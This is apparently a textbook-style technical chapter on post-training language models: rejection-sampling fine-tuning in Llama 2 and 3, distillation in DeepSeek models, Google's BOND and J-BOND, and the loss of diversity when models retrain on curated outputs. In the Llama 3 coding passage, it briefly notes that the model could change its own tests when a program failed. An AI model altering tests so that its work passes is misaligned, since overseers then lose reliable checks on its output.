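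"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" describes the loss of rhyming ability as forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it trains on new data. This usually happens when new training overwrites something in the weights. But each version here started from the base model, so a more likely explanation is that V2's selected samples contained too few good rhymes. V2 may have produced fewer of them, or the reward model may have scored other qualities more highly.

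The remedy fits that explanation. If the developer pools samples from $m$ versions in equal shares, the distribution before selection is

$$\mu(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\pi_i(y) \;\ge\; \frac{\pi_j(y)}{m} \quad \text{for every version } j$$

If the pool mixes $m$ versions equally, an answer keeps at least $1/m$ of the probability that any one version gave it. Suppose V1 rhymed in 60% of its poems and V2 in 20%. An equal mix would contain 40% rhyming poems, and selection could raise that share. Without V1's samples, V3 could learn rhyming only from the 20% of V2's poems that rhyme. Keeping the older samples takes little extra compute because the developer has already generated them, but they come from weaker models, which is a reason to reuse only the best.

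### The smaller models learned from the largest

Meta generated samples for selection only with the 70-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned the 7-, 13- and 34-billion-parameter models on the selected answers. For these smaller models, the method was ordinary distillation from a stronger teacher, so any improvement combines the benefits of selection and of learning from a larger model. Touvron and colleagues left analysis of this distillation's effect for future work.

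Lambert discusses a known weakness of this kind of distillation in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*. The student trains on text the teacher wrote, but in use it must continue its own text, including mistakes the teacher would not have made. In a classic analysis of imitation learning, the resulting loss can grow with the square of the output's length. Training on the student's own attempts can reduce this to linear growth. Lambert warns that the result is only an analogy for language models, but it suggests one use for the PPO stage. Meta ran PPO on models of every size, so each small model then learned from its own answers.

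### How much the versions improved

Meta compared the successive versions of Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT on 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts. When Meta's own reward models judged the responses, Llama 2-Chat won more than half of the comparisons on both safety and helpfulness after V3. Those reward models could be biased toward a model trained to maximize their scores, so Meta also used GPT-4. Llama 2-Chat's advantage was smaller with GPT-4 as the judge, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the comparisons.

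Human raters judged the model less favorably. On about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, with three raters each, the 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Excluding ties, it won about 53%. The prompts included no programming or reasoning tasks, and raters agreed least when two models were closely matched, as these were.

The researchers also checked for over-optimization by scoring the models with a separate reward model trained on public data. They had not yet seen its scores diverge from those of their own reward models, and they suspected that the repeated updates helped. That is plausible, because a flaw that one reward model rewards may disappear once annotators compare answers that contain it. But two reward models can share a weakness, such as scoring long answers too highly, so their agreement is weaker evidence than human ratings.

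The gains across versions can't be credited to selection or PPO alone, since the amount of preference data and the quality of the reward models also increased. *RS-DPO* (2024) compares the two methods more directly on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model. With the same reward model and 10,300 training samples, PPO scored 5.22 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations graded out of 10, and rejection sampling scored 4.84. PPO also did better in AlpacaFarm. However, rejection sampling reached 5.23 with the same reward model and a different set of 12,193 samples, so the choice of data mattered about as much as the choice of algorithm.

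### Llama 3: selection without PPO

A year later Meta kept the selection step and dropped PPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, the researchers typically drew 10 to 30 answers per prompt from the best model of the previous round, or from the best one for a particular skill. A reward model selected the best answer to each prompt. The researchers used these answers and other data for SFT, then applied DPO using the newest human comparisons. They had also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions.

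Unlike SFT, DPO trains the model to prefer chosen answers over rejected ones. It also recovers some of PPO's depth, because the comparisons came mostly from the best models of recent rounds. Llama 3 is therefore evidence that a strong production model doesn't need a policy gradient, but it doesn't show that selected samples are enough by themselves.

Meta's experience with programming tasks shows how much training a model on its own outputs depends on how those outputs are judged. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter models improved a great deal when they trained on data from a larger model. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, gained nothing from training on its own generated data, and sometimes got worse. Meta then added external checks. It ran each program through a syntax checker and tests, sent failures back to the model for revision, and kept only the dialogues that passed, about a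 million. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. The tests were an imperfect check because the model wrote them and could change them when a program failed.

Earlier versions of Llama 3 scored other programming answers, giving one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta kept only answers that earned both. This stricter filter lowered benchmark scores, mainly because it removed too many difficult prompts. Meta recovered the loss by revising answers to the hardest prompts until they passed the filter. Choosing the best of $K$ avoids this problem because it keeps one answer to every prompt, even if that answer is poor.

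Selection by reward model did not remove every unwanted pattern either. In early rounds the training data contained too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies, and the researchers had to write rules to remove or rebalance them. They also scored data in two ways, with the reward model and by prompting Llama 3 for a rating. The two scores often differed, and the researchers kept examples that scored highly on either.

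### DeepSeek-R1 and later models

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used a different order for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. According to its technical report, it first applied reinforcement learning to a lightly fine-tuned model, then sampled several answers per question from that model and kept the correct ones. It also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 on other subjects. It fine-tuned its original base model on all of them, then applied reinforcement learning again. The filtering preserved what the model had learned through reinforcement learning while removing side effects that the reward had not penalized. DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to train smaller models from other developers, much as Meta had used its largest model's samples.

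By 2026 some developers had moved from imitating selected answers to a more detailed form of distillation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and programming, each trained by fine-tuning and then GRPO. More than ten of these models then teach a single student, which lowers the loss

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is a specialist and $w_i$ its weight. The student writes the samples, and the teachers supply their probabilities for every possible next token at every position. This on-policy distillation replaced a stage of mixed reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had used for its previous model.

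On-policy distillation combines imitation with the depth that Touvron and colleagues attributed to PPO, since the samples change as the student does. It also gives the student far more information than selecting the best sample. Choosing the best of 30 answers conveys at most $\ln 30$, or 3.4 nats, about a prompt, however long the answers are, while a teacher's probabilities provide guidance at every token. However, the developer must already have a better teacher, and DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to produce its teacher.

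DeepSeek also stopped using conventional reward models that return a single number. For tasks without an automatic check, the model being trained judges answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. This needs few human annotations, but the model may miss the same errors when judging that it makes when answering.

Lambert lists Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and Zhipu AI's GLM-5 as other leading models trained with newer forms of distillation. He also describes self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model given extra information. Cursor, which makes programming software, trained Composer 2.5 this way, using targeted written feedback on the model's own attempts instead of a filter. Less public information is available on rejection sampling itself, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*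 (2025) notes that the literature poorly documents practical details such as which prompts to use and how to order the stages.

Researchers who work on agents, models that use software tools to complete tasks over many steps, disclose more about their filters. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls rejection sampling a standard method for training agents. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a project on weather questions, tests rejection sampling alone, reinforcement learning alone, and rejection sampling followed by reinforcement learning. Its filter keeps at most two fully correct attempts per question, giving priority to those with fewer errors, fewer steps and shorter text. Of the 27-billion-parameter model's attempts, 3,125 (55%) earned full credit and used the required tool, compared with 1,801 (32%) of the 4-billion-parameter model's.

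Filtering whole answers is wasteful on long tasks. If a task has five parts and the model has a 70% chance of completing each, only 17% of attempts complete all five. *WEFT* (2026) checks each part separately. When a part fails, the software restores the state before it and has the teacher model retry only that part. In this example, allowing one retry per part would raise the success rate to 62%. WEFT uses the completed attempts for SFT and then applies reinforcement learning, the same order as in Llama 2-Chat.

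## BOND: training a model to match its own best-of-n distribution

BOND (Best-of-N Distillation) combines imitation of selected samples with reinforcement learning in every training update, whereas Llama 2-Chat and DeepSeek-R1 went through them in separate stages. Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the method in 2024, and Google has used it to train several of its Gemma models. Both parts of the update train the model toward the best-of-n distribution, which makes it easier to see where imitation and policy gradients differ.

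### The cost of best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling can work better than training against the same reward model. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 human demonstrations of answering questions by searching the web through a text-only browser. They fitted a reward model to about 16,000 comparisons between answers, then used it either to train with PPO and a KL penalty or to pick the best of 64 answers with no further training. With the largest model (175 billion parameters), raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to the fine-tuned model's single answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the PPO model's answers. Combining PPO with best-of-64 did little better than best-of-64 alone.

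If the reward model's scores had decided these comparisons, best-of-64 would have won about 98.5% of them. The gap between that and 68% shows how loosely the reward model's ranking matched the raters'.

Nakano and colleagues offer several reasons why PPO did worse. Making sixty-four attempts let the model visit many more websites and judge afterwards which had been useful. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from the fine-tuned model and from best-of-n selection, so it may have been easier for PPO to exploit. PPO also needed tuning. They also point out that PPO lowers the model's entropy, so combining the two methods gives selection less varied answers to choose from. In AlpacaFarm, however, PPO did slightly better than best-of-n.

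Best-of-64 requires 64 complete attempts for every answer, in this case with up to 100 browsing actions each. BOND moves that extra computation into training, so the finished model needs only one sample.

### Estimating an output's rank

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has the same aim, but it needs only examples of winning outputs. BOND also needs to know how likely best-of-n is to return any particular output, including one that the model in training has just written. That probability depends on the output's rank $F$ among the reference model's outputs. Nobody can compute $F$ exactly, so Sessa and colleagues draw $k$ outputs from the reference model for the same prompt and count:

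$$\hat F(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\big[r(y_i) \le r(y)\big]$$

The first experiments used $k = 16$ samples to estimate $F$, which gives a standard error of 0.125 for a median output. Because best-of-n weights outputs by $F^{n-1}$, small errors in the estimate matter more as $n$ grows. If an output beats 15 of the 16 samples instead of 14, its estimated weight is 1.6 times as large at $n=8$ and 77 times as large at $n=64$. The researchers also trained a separate network to predict the rank, using one fresh sample per prompt, and got similar results.

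### Forward and backward divergence

The order of the two distributions in a KL divergence matters here, as it did for SuperHF's penalty. Write $\pi_n$ for the best-of-n distribution and $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training. The forward divergence averages over outputs from the target:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_n}\big[\ln \pi_n(y) - \ln \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

Only the second term depends on the weights, and it is the SFT loss on best-of-n samples. Minimizing the forward divergence is therefore the same as rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

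The backward divergence, $\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_n)$, which many papers call reverse KL, averages over the model's own outputs. The best-of-n distribution is the RLHF optimum for a reward equal to the logarithm of the rank, so minimizing the backward divergence from it is the same as maximizing that RLHF objective, and is therefore reinforcement learning. Sessa and colleagues minimize it with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm that weights each sample by its reward minus a baseline. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) also derives the ordinary RLHF objective, with a minor correction, from a backward divergence, so the link is not specific to best-of-n.

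If the model could match the target exactly, the direction of the divergence would make no difference, since both divergences are zero only when the two distributions are equal. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows that their gradients also agree to first order when the model is close to the target. The direction matters when the model is far from the target or can't represent it.

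Suppose a student model can't distinguish two prompts and must use one distribution for both. A generic answer suits either prompt, and each prompt also has a specific answer that is nearly useless for the other. The student minimizes its average divergence from the two target distributions.

| Distribution | Generic answer | Specific to prompt 1 | Specific to prompt 2 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
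| Target for prompt 1 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.74 |
| Target for prompt 2 | 50% | 1% | 49% | 0.74 |
| Student, forward | 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.04 |
| Student, equal mixture | 65% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 0.89 |
| Student, backward | 78% | 11% | 11% | 0.68 |

The forward student is penalized heavily for leaving out anything that either target often produces, so a quarter of the time it gives an answer meant for the other prompt. The backward penalty is large when the student produces something the target almost never does, so the backward student falls back on the generic answer, which is safe for both prompts, and its output is less varied than either target's.

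The forward student's extra entropy follows a rule. Zucchet and Linderman prove that for a network with the usual output layer, trained to convergence,

$$H(\text{student}) = H(\text{teacher}) + \text{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})$$

on average over the training data, where $H$ is the entropy. In the example, the targets' 0.74 nats plus a remaining divergence of 0.30 gives 1.04. There is no such rule for the backward direction. In their simulations it usually narrowed the student, but it widened the student when the targets were too many or too spread out to fit.

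### Why BOND uses a mixture

Sessa and colleagues wanted to avoid both an overly spread-out model and a collapsed one, so they minimize a weighted average known as the Jeffreys divergence:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_\theta) + \lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_n)$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is imitation of the selected samples, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is a policy gradient.

BOND compared $\lambda = 0$, 0.5 and 1 on XSum, a standard news summarization dataset. The model was a fine-tuned T5, an older Google language model, and the reward model judged whether the article supported the summary. At $n=8$, the equal mixture reduced both divergences, while each pure version did well on only one. The mixture raised the average log rank of the summaries about as much as the pure policy gradient did, and pure imitation raised it less. The results for $n=4$ and $n=16$ were similar.

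This is the closest comparison so far between imitation and reinforcement learning, because the starting model, the scores and the target were all the same. It is still biased toward reinforcement learning, because the average log rank is exactly the reward that the backward term maximizes. Imitation also trained on selected outputs from the reference model, while the policy gradient used fresh outputs from the model in training. The researchers did not measure how varied the summaries were, although the worry about collapse motivated the mixture.

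### The moving anchor

A fixed $n$ limits how far training can go, and a large $n$ takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to errors in the estimated ranks. BOND avoids these problems by repeating a step with a small $n$, because rounds of selection compound. It draws comparison samples from an anchor model, which starts as the reference model. Training moves the model toward the anchor's best-of-$n$ distribution, then the developer replaces the anchor with the improved model and repeats the process. With $n=2$ and a perfect fit each time, ten rounds would be equivalent to best-of-1,024 sampling from the reference model.

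On XSum, Sessa and colleagues replaced the anchor every 1,000 steps. With a fixed anchor, the reward leveled off early, and earliest for the smallest $n$. With a moving anchor, it kept rising, faster for $n=4$ than for $n=2$. The moving anchor reduced the computation needed, but the gain in rank at a given KL divergence from the original model was essentially the same either way.

### J-BOND

For large models even 16 comparison samples per prompt are too many, because generating text takes most of the time in this kind of training. J-BOND, the practical version, uses $n=2$ and draws only three outputs per prompt: two from the anchor and one from the model in training. One update then combines three things:

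1. Imitation: SFT on the better of the two anchor samples.
2. Policy gradient: a penalty on the model's own sample if it scores below both anchor samples, along with the usual KL term toward the anchor.
3. Anchor update: a small step of the anchor's weights toward the model's.

The penalty replaces the log rank, which two samples can't estimate usefully. The estimated rank could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. An output at rank $u$ scores below both anchor samples with probability $(1-u)^2$. Sessa and colleagues chose the penalty $a$ so that its expected value is right for a median output:

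$$a\,(1-0.5)^2 = \ln 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = -\ln 16 \approx -2.77$$

The approximation is good for most poor outputs and deliberately crude at the extremes. At the 10th percentile, the expected penalty is −2.25 and the true log rank is −2.30, but at the 1st percentile they are −2.72 and −4.61. An output that beats either anchor sample gets no extra reward for being excellent, and the researchers saw no gain from also rewarding outputs between the two samples.

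The third step replaces the sudden swaps of the anchor with an exponential moving average:

$$\theta_{\text{anchor}} \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{anchor}} + \eta\,\theta$$

At $\eta = 0.02$ the anchor trails the model by roughly 50 steps. Gemma 7B trained this way gained reward as fast as it did when the anchor was swapped every 50 steps, but drifted much less from the original model. A larger $\eta$ raised the reward faster. An optional extra KL penalty toward the anchor slowed the drift and improved the trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

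### J-BOND against ordinary RLHF

The main comparison also used Gemma 7B, trained on conversational prompts with a large reward model. The baseline was REINFORCE on the standard RLHF objective, with two samples per prompt and four strengths of KL penalty, from 0.001 to 1. J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE did with any of the four penalties. J-BOND's divergence grew steadily throughout training, while REINFORCE's results depended heavily on the penalty.

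J-BOND's advantage over REINFORCE must come from the optimization rather than a better target. By definition, the RLHF optimum has the highest average reward possible at its KL divergence, so the best-of-n distribution can at most equal it. REINFORCE must therefore have fallen short of its own optimum, while J-BOND came closer to what was achievable. The imitation term and the slowly moving anchor are both plausible causes. J-BOND also drew three samples per prompt, while REINFORCE drew two.

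Sessa and colleagues consider it an advantage that the developer doesn't have to choose the penalty's strength in advance. But the penalty now applies to a moving anchor, so it limits how fast the model drifts but not how far. The developer must instead decide when to stop training, and reward model scores that keep rising don't help with that decision.

The evidence that J-BOND makes better models is weaker. The July 2024 paper's abstract claims better results than other RLHF algorithms on several benchmarks, but the paper directly compares J-BOND with REINFORCE only on reward and KL divergence, and the reward comes from the same model that guided the training. Google also used J-BOND for Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1. Gemma 1.1 7B did better than Mistral 7B v0.2 on safety and instruction following. The two models differ in nearly everything, so this result shows that J-BOND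 can produce a competitive model but is little evidence of how it compares with PPO or plain imitation.

### BOND in later Gemma models

Google continued to use BOND in Gemma 3. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), post-training combined distillation from a larger model with a reinforcement-learning phase based on "improved versions" of BOND, WARM and WARP. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and WARP averages the weights of several trained policies. The rewards came from reward models fitted to human feedback, from running code and from checking answers to mathematics problems.

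The last two kinds of reward fit the original J-BOND poorly. If the anchor solves a problem 10% of the time, a wrong answer scores below both anchor samples only when both are right, which happens 1% of the time. The policy-gradient part would therefore rarely penalize mistakes on hard problems, and most of the useful signal would come from imitation. The improved version may well have dealt with this, but the Gemma 3 report gives no details of the changes.

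On Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models, Gemma 3's 27-billion-parameter version scored 1338 in preliminary results and Gemma 2's scored 1220, a gap that corresponds to Gemma 3 winning about two comparisons in three. Google also changed the architecture, training data, teacher and rewards, so BOND's share of the gain is unknown. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, with the addition of reasoning before the answer. It doesn't mention BOND by name, though Google may still use it.

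### Does the direction or the sampling narrow a model?

In BOND, a forward divergence over whole outputs requires samples from the target and a backward one requires samples from the student, so the direction of the divergence and the source of the samples change together. If a model trained by policy gradient turns out less varied, either could be the cause.

Zucchet and Linderman separated the effect of the divergence's direction from the effect of who wrote the training text. When a teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token, the developer can compute either divergence at each position, whoever wrote the text. They trained a small Qwen3 base model to imitate each of three larger Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, using all four combinations of direction and sampling. Forward divergence raised the student's entropy and backward divergence lowered it, with both kinds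 of samples. Training on the student's own samples gave slightly higher entropy than training on the teacher's, but this effect was two to three times smaller than the effect of direction. Each curve comes from a single run, but the pattern held for all three teachers.

Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, trace the narrowing to a part of the backward KL gradient that keeps pushing up the target token even when the student already matches the teacher. They propose a loss that removes this part and report a better balance between accuracy and diversity.

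A second experiment by Zucchet and Linderman is closer to BOND, because the teacher and the student were the same model. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B Instruct on chemistry questions, with a teacher that also received feedback on how to solve the task, which made its outputs less varied than the student's. With the backward divergence, the student's outputs became even less varied, this carried over to the next teacher, and entropy collapsed. Entropy also collapsed when the teacher was always the latest version of the student. It stayed stable with an equal mixture of the forward and backward divergences and a teacher that was a moving average of the student. J-BOND makes the same two choices, although its Jeffreys divergence is a slightly different mixture. As long as entropy did not collapse, the settings changed accuracy by only a few percentage points.

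These results support BOND's design indirectly, because they concern teachers that guide every token, whereas BOND has only a score for each whole output. They still make it likely that part of the diversity lost in RLHF comes from the backward divergence in its objective, and that imitating selected samples would lose less diversity with the same scores and amount of selection.

Imitation still narrows a model when the target is narrow. Zucchet and Linderman found that SFT lowered the entropy of OLMo 2 models, even though it minimizes a forward divergence, because the fine-tuning data had low entropy. Minimizing a forward divergence only guarantees that a converged student is at least as varied as its data. Repeated selection can leave the target with almost no variety, and a student that matched such a target would give the same answer almost every time, whichever divergence the developer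 had minimized.

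## Repeated training on curated outputs: when diversity disappears

Repeated selection can happen without anyone planning it. The image generator Midjourney offers four images for each prompt, and the user can pick one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects only the enlarged images, and developers can train new models on them. LAION-Aesthetics, a dataset drawn from the web, includes generated images that a reward model selected. If each generation of models trains on the outputs people liked from the last, the result is rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the scale of the web. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out the long-term effects of such a loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

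### How each round changes the model

In each round, the current model $p_t$ makes $K$ outputs, a person chooses one, and the next model trains only on the chosen outputs. Unlike the judge in best-of-n, the person doesn't always take the highest-scoring output. The chance of choosing an output rises with its reward:

$$P(\text{choose } x_k) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}$$

With two outputs this is the Bradley-Terry model. If the next model fits unlimited data perfectly, its distribution is

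$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,H_t(x), \qquad H_t(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K-1} e^{r(x_j)}}\right]$$

where the average is over the $K-1$ competing outputs, drawn from the same model. An output gains probability when $H_t$ is above 1. As with best-of-n, no output can become more than $K$ times as likely in one round.

When $K$ is very large, $H_t(x)$ approaches $e^{r(x)}$ divided by its average over the model's outputs. After $t$ rounds, the loop has multiplied each output's original probability by $e^{t\,r(x)}$, apart from normalization. The result is the RLHF optimum with $\beta = 1/t$. Ten rounds of choosing and retraining therefore have the same effect as RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$, without anyone computing a reward or training on the rejected outputs. The equivalent penalty weakens with each round of curation, whereas a developer who uses RLHF sets $\beta$ once.

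### Why the highest reward takes over

Ferbach and colleagues' proof is easier to follow with $s(x) = e^{r(x)}$ as the strength of an output. Among $K$ given outputs, the chosen one has an average strength of $\sum s_i^2 / \sum s_i$, while one picked at random has $\sum s_i / K$. The difference is

$$\frac{\sum_{i<j}(s_i - s_j)^2}{K\sum_i s_i}$$

which is positive unless all the outputs are equally strong. Averaging over the model's outputs, and using the fact that no strength exceeds the maximum $s_*$, gives

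$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[s] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_t[s] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}_t(s)}{s_*}$$

Average strength therefore rises in every round, and it rises faster when the variance in strength is larger. But it can never exceed $s_*$, so the total gain is finite and the variance must approach zero. Outputs with strength near $s_*$ never lose probability as a group, so the variance can approach zero only if the remaining probability shifts to them.

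Repeated training on curated outputs eventually leaves only the highest-reward outputs that the first model could produce, in their original relative proportions. This exact convergence requires the first model to give those outputs positive probability. It also assumes that people's preferences stay fixed. If people grew bored with a common style, the process would slow or change direction.

### Two styles, one slightly preferred

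Suppose a model draws half its pictures in style A and half in style B, and people choose A over B 55% of the time. The strength of A is then $0.55/0.45 = 1.22$ times that of B. With two pictures to choose from, the share $a$ of style A changes by

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + 0.1\,a_t(1-a_t)$$

because a choice between the styles comes up $2a(1-a)$ of the time, and A wins it 5 points more often than a coin flip would. The same calculation for larger sets gives these shares of style A:

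| Rounds | Choice of 2 | Choice of 4 | Very large choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 53.8% | 55.0% |
| 5 | 62.3% | 68.0% | 73.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.0% | 88.1% |
| 20 | 88.5% | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| 40 | 98.4% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

After one round, the change would be barely detectable in a survey of the pictures. After 40 rounds, style B is almost gone, even though people chose it over style A 45% of the time. A judge that always preferred A would have raised A's share to 94% in one round of best-of-4. The randomness in people's choices slows the loss of diversity but doesn't prevent it.

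The less preferred style loses out even if it starts with a large majority. If B began with 90% of the pictures and each selection were made from a very large number of options, A would overtake B after 11 rounds.

### Mixing in real data

Web datasets also contain photographs and other work that no model made. Ferbach and colleagues' second setting adds such data in every round:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \lambda\,H_t(x)\,p_t(x)}{1+\lambda}$$

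Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of the real data, or of the original model's outputs, and $\lambda$ is the ratio of curated data to reference data. The loop starts from $p_{\text{ref}}$. Average strength then stays above its starting value by at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^3}\cdot\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{ref}}(s)}{s_*}$$

and, if $\lambda$ is below $1/(K-1)$, the distance from the reference has a fixed limit, however many rounds follow:

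$$\text{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) \le -\ln\big(1-\lambda(K-1)\big)$$

The condition means that curated outputs make up less than $1/K$ of each training set. When people choose among four outputs, the limit is a quarter, and if curated outputs make up a tenth, the KL divergence stays below 0.41 nats. The proof uses the cap on $H_t$, which means that curation can multiply a probability by at most $K$. The reference data dilute that increase in every round, and below the threshold they dilute it enough to keep the total increase finite.

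The update also guarantees, for any $K$, that every output keeps at least $1/(1+\lambda)$ of its reference probability, because the reference data alone supply that much. In the two-style example, with equal parts real and curated data and each curated output chosen from four, style A settles at 53.7% instead of approaching 100%.

Both this mixture and the KL penalty in RLHF tie the model to a reference, but the KL penalty lets the model drop most of its old outputs if the reward for the rest is high enough. With equal parts real and curated data, even an output with an extremely high score can take over little more than half the distribution. But the mixture preserves bad outputs as well as good ones. RLHF can remove nearly all blurred images, for example, while under the mixture, if a tenth of the real images are blurred, at least a twentieth of the model's images will stay blurred, so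 the average reward can't approach its maximum.

### Experiments with small images

Ferbach and colleagues first tested the theory on points in a plane. Their data formed eight clusters, and the reward favored points near the center of one. After five rounds of training on curated points alone, the model produced only that cluster. When the training data was half real and half curated, the model still produced all eight clusters, but the favored one became denser.

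They then trained an image model on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which show ten kinds of objects and animals. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images, of which the simulated choice kept 2,500. The rewards came from a classifier that identified 92% of test images correctly.

In the first experiment, the reward was five times the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane. Over ten rounds, the reward rose steadily and the model's output collapsed to airplanes.

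The second experiment is closer to what might happen by accident. The reward was the classifier's confidence in its own answer, whatever that answer was, so it was not designed to favor any class. But the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the classes became increasingly unequal over the rounds. Three independent runs gave similar results. With two parts real data to one part curated, the classes stayed roughly equal, while the reward rose and then leveled off. The guaranteed minimum helps explain this, since a class with a tenth of the real images could not fall below 6.7% if the model fitted its data well.

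A similar hidden preference could enter web data through the people who choose which outputs to share. The documentation for Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a set of ratings used in selecting LAION-Aesthetics, warns that its raters were mostly from Western, educated and rich countries. Ferbach and colleagues think a similar bias is likely in JourneyDB. Their experiments are better evidence of the mechanism than of how fast it would act on the web, where the outputs come from many models and many kinds of people choose among them.

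### How this differs from model collapse

"Model collapse" usually refers to damage from training on unfiltered model outputs. Shumailov, Alemohammad and their colleagues found that models degraded severely when trained repeatedly on such outputs alone. That damage comes from sampling drift and training errors, so unlimited samples and a perfect fit would prevent it.

Curation narrows the target itself, so diversity would disappear even with perfect training. A larger sample or a better network reduces the loss caused by sampling and training errors, but not the loss caused by curation. Curation also affects quality differently from these errors. In Ferbach and colleagues' image experiments, curation raised precision, which measures how realistic the generated images are, so a developer who checked only individual images would have seen an improvement. When the model trained on curated images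 alone, a standard measure of distance from the real images became much worse, mostly because the mix of classes had changed.

Real data help with both problems. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, without curation, a model that starts close enough to the best achievable fit will return to it even when most of the training data are synthetic, provided that this fit is close enough to the real data. An earlier proof covered only cases where less than one third of the data were synthetic. With curation, a model that matches the real distribution does not stay there, because people's choices pull it away in every round.

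Reusing the outputs of older models has a more limited effect. If each new model trains on unfiltered outputs from all its predecessors in fixed relative proportions, the model's output distribution soon stops changing. This prevents further decline, but it also keeps the model from getting closer to the real data.

### When people disagree about the same outputs

Ferbach and colleagues' model uses the same reward function for everyone. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) add a random term $\varepsilon$ to each output's reward. This term covers both differences in taste between people and inconsistency within one person. The loop still converges, and without reference data it converges to the outputs with the highest average value of $e^{r+\varepsilon}$. This kind of disagreement doesn't preserve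 diversity, because the outputs still have a single overall ranking.

It can change which outputs win, however. If the random term follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $e^{r+\varepsilon}$ is

$$e^{\,r+\sigma^2/2}$$

Suppose the reward people assign to one picture varies with a standard deviation of 1, while everyone assigns the same reward to another. When each selection is made from a very large number of pictures, disagreement helps the first picture as much as an extra half point of average reward would. The loop can therefore favor a picture that some people love and others dislike over one that everyone likes and that has a slightly higher average reward.

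Zhao and colleagues also find that the loop is unstable without reference data, meaning that a small change in the rewards can completely change the result. If people prefer style A to style B 50.1% of the time, A eventually takes over, but at 49.9% B does. When each choice is among $K$ outputs, they prove that the loop is stable and has a single end point if reference data make up more than $(K-1)/K$ of the training set. This is the same threshold as in Ferbach and colleagues' bound. Falling below it need not be harmful, since Zhao and colleagues also prove that, under further assumptions, the loop converges with any positive share of reference data when each choice is among infinitely many outputs.

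### When groups want different things

Disagreement does protect diversity when groups have different favorites. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, study a loop with two reward functions. The first governs each choice with probability $q$ and the second with probability $1-q$. The model can then settle on a mixture of both groups' favorites, without any real data, under these conditions:

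- The first model already produces some favorites of each group, and no output is a favorite of both.
- Each group scores the other group's favorites well below its own.
- All other outputs lose probability in every round, so there is no compromise that both groups like well enough to keep it growing.
- People choose from a very large set, and each group makes enough of the choices to outweigh any support for the other group's favorites.

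The researchers call that unintended support leakage. Let $\kappa_1$ be an upper bound on how strongly the first reward supports the second group's favorites compared with its own, and let $\kappa_2$ be the same for the second reward. If the first group's favorites settle at a share $a_\infty$, then

$$\frac{q-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1} \;\le\; a_\infty \;\le\; \frac{q}{1-\kappa_2}$$

If the first group makes 30% of the choices and both leakage factors are 0.1, its favorites end up making up between 22% and 33% of the outputs. As leakage approaches zero, their share approaches 30%.

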